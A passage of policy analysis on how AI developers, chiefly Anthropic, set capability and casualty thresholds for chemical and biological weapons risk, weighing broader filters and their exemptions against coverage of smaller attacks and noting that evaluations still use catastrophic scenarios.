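In May, Anthropic raised its standard for AI assistance from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, which Anthropic (2026) described as a way to better track the threat of concern. The revision also lowered the severity standard from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable damage. The two standards can change separately, so a developer could cover crude weapons without covering ordinary productivity gains.

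The older phrase remains in the threshold for known weapons, where it applies to people with basic training. Being more productive may not be enough for them, because they lack skills that no summary of the literature can supply. But the phrase still leaves open how much help is significant, and Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold.

The strongest reason to count less severe outcomes is that most past attacks have caused them. Few of the chemical attacks that Amazon's researchers examined reached even 100 casualties. A policy that covers only attacks with thousands of victims would exclude almost all recorded attacks, so a model could make attacks of the usual size more common without coming near the threshold. Anthropic gave some support to a broader view in its first risk report, where it said that even a relatively modest increase in the risk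 of a chemical or biological attack should be a high priority.

Defenders of high floors can reply that past attacks are a poor guide to the danger that AI adds. They fear that a model will enable terrorists to do something they have never managed, such as cause an epidemic. Few people can judge that danger, and if they spend their time on attacks that would injure a dozen people, they may miss signs of one that could kill millions. The IAEA had this kind of trouble with Iraq's secret weapons programme.

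A filter that guards against small attacks would also hinder ordinary users, because it has to cover more of chemistry and biology, much of which has both good and bad uses. Anthropic already grants exemptions to researchers whose work its biological filters would block. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also have them, not counting cleared government staff. Wider filters would mean more exemptions, and each one adds an account that an attacker might steal.

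These burdens are largest if every threshold triggers the same response, but developers already vary it. For chemical weapons, Anthropic monitors use of its models and blocks only high-priority material that has no ordinary scientific purpose, whereas its filters for biology are broader. European law's lowest threshold, a single death, applies to reporting an incident afterwards, so it doesn't limit what a chemist can ask a model. Covering smaller attacks with lighter measures like these would hinder ordinary researchers much less than extending the strictest filters to them.

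Developers also guard against attacks too small to meet their high thresholds, by training their models to refuse weapons requests of any size and banning such use in their terms. But outsiders can check less about these general rules than about a threshold. Anthropic promises to publish an argument about catastrophic harm but makes no similar promise about an attack that would hurt 30 people, so readers have to take the company's word that its ordinary safeguards are enough.

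Changing the casualty threshold in a policy would achieve little if the tests stayed the same. An evaluator who asks experts to imagine 3,000 casualties will learn almost nothing about an attack with 60, even if the law now requires the company to consider such an attack. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the weapons trials that Anthropic published this year still had participants work on catastrophic scenarios.
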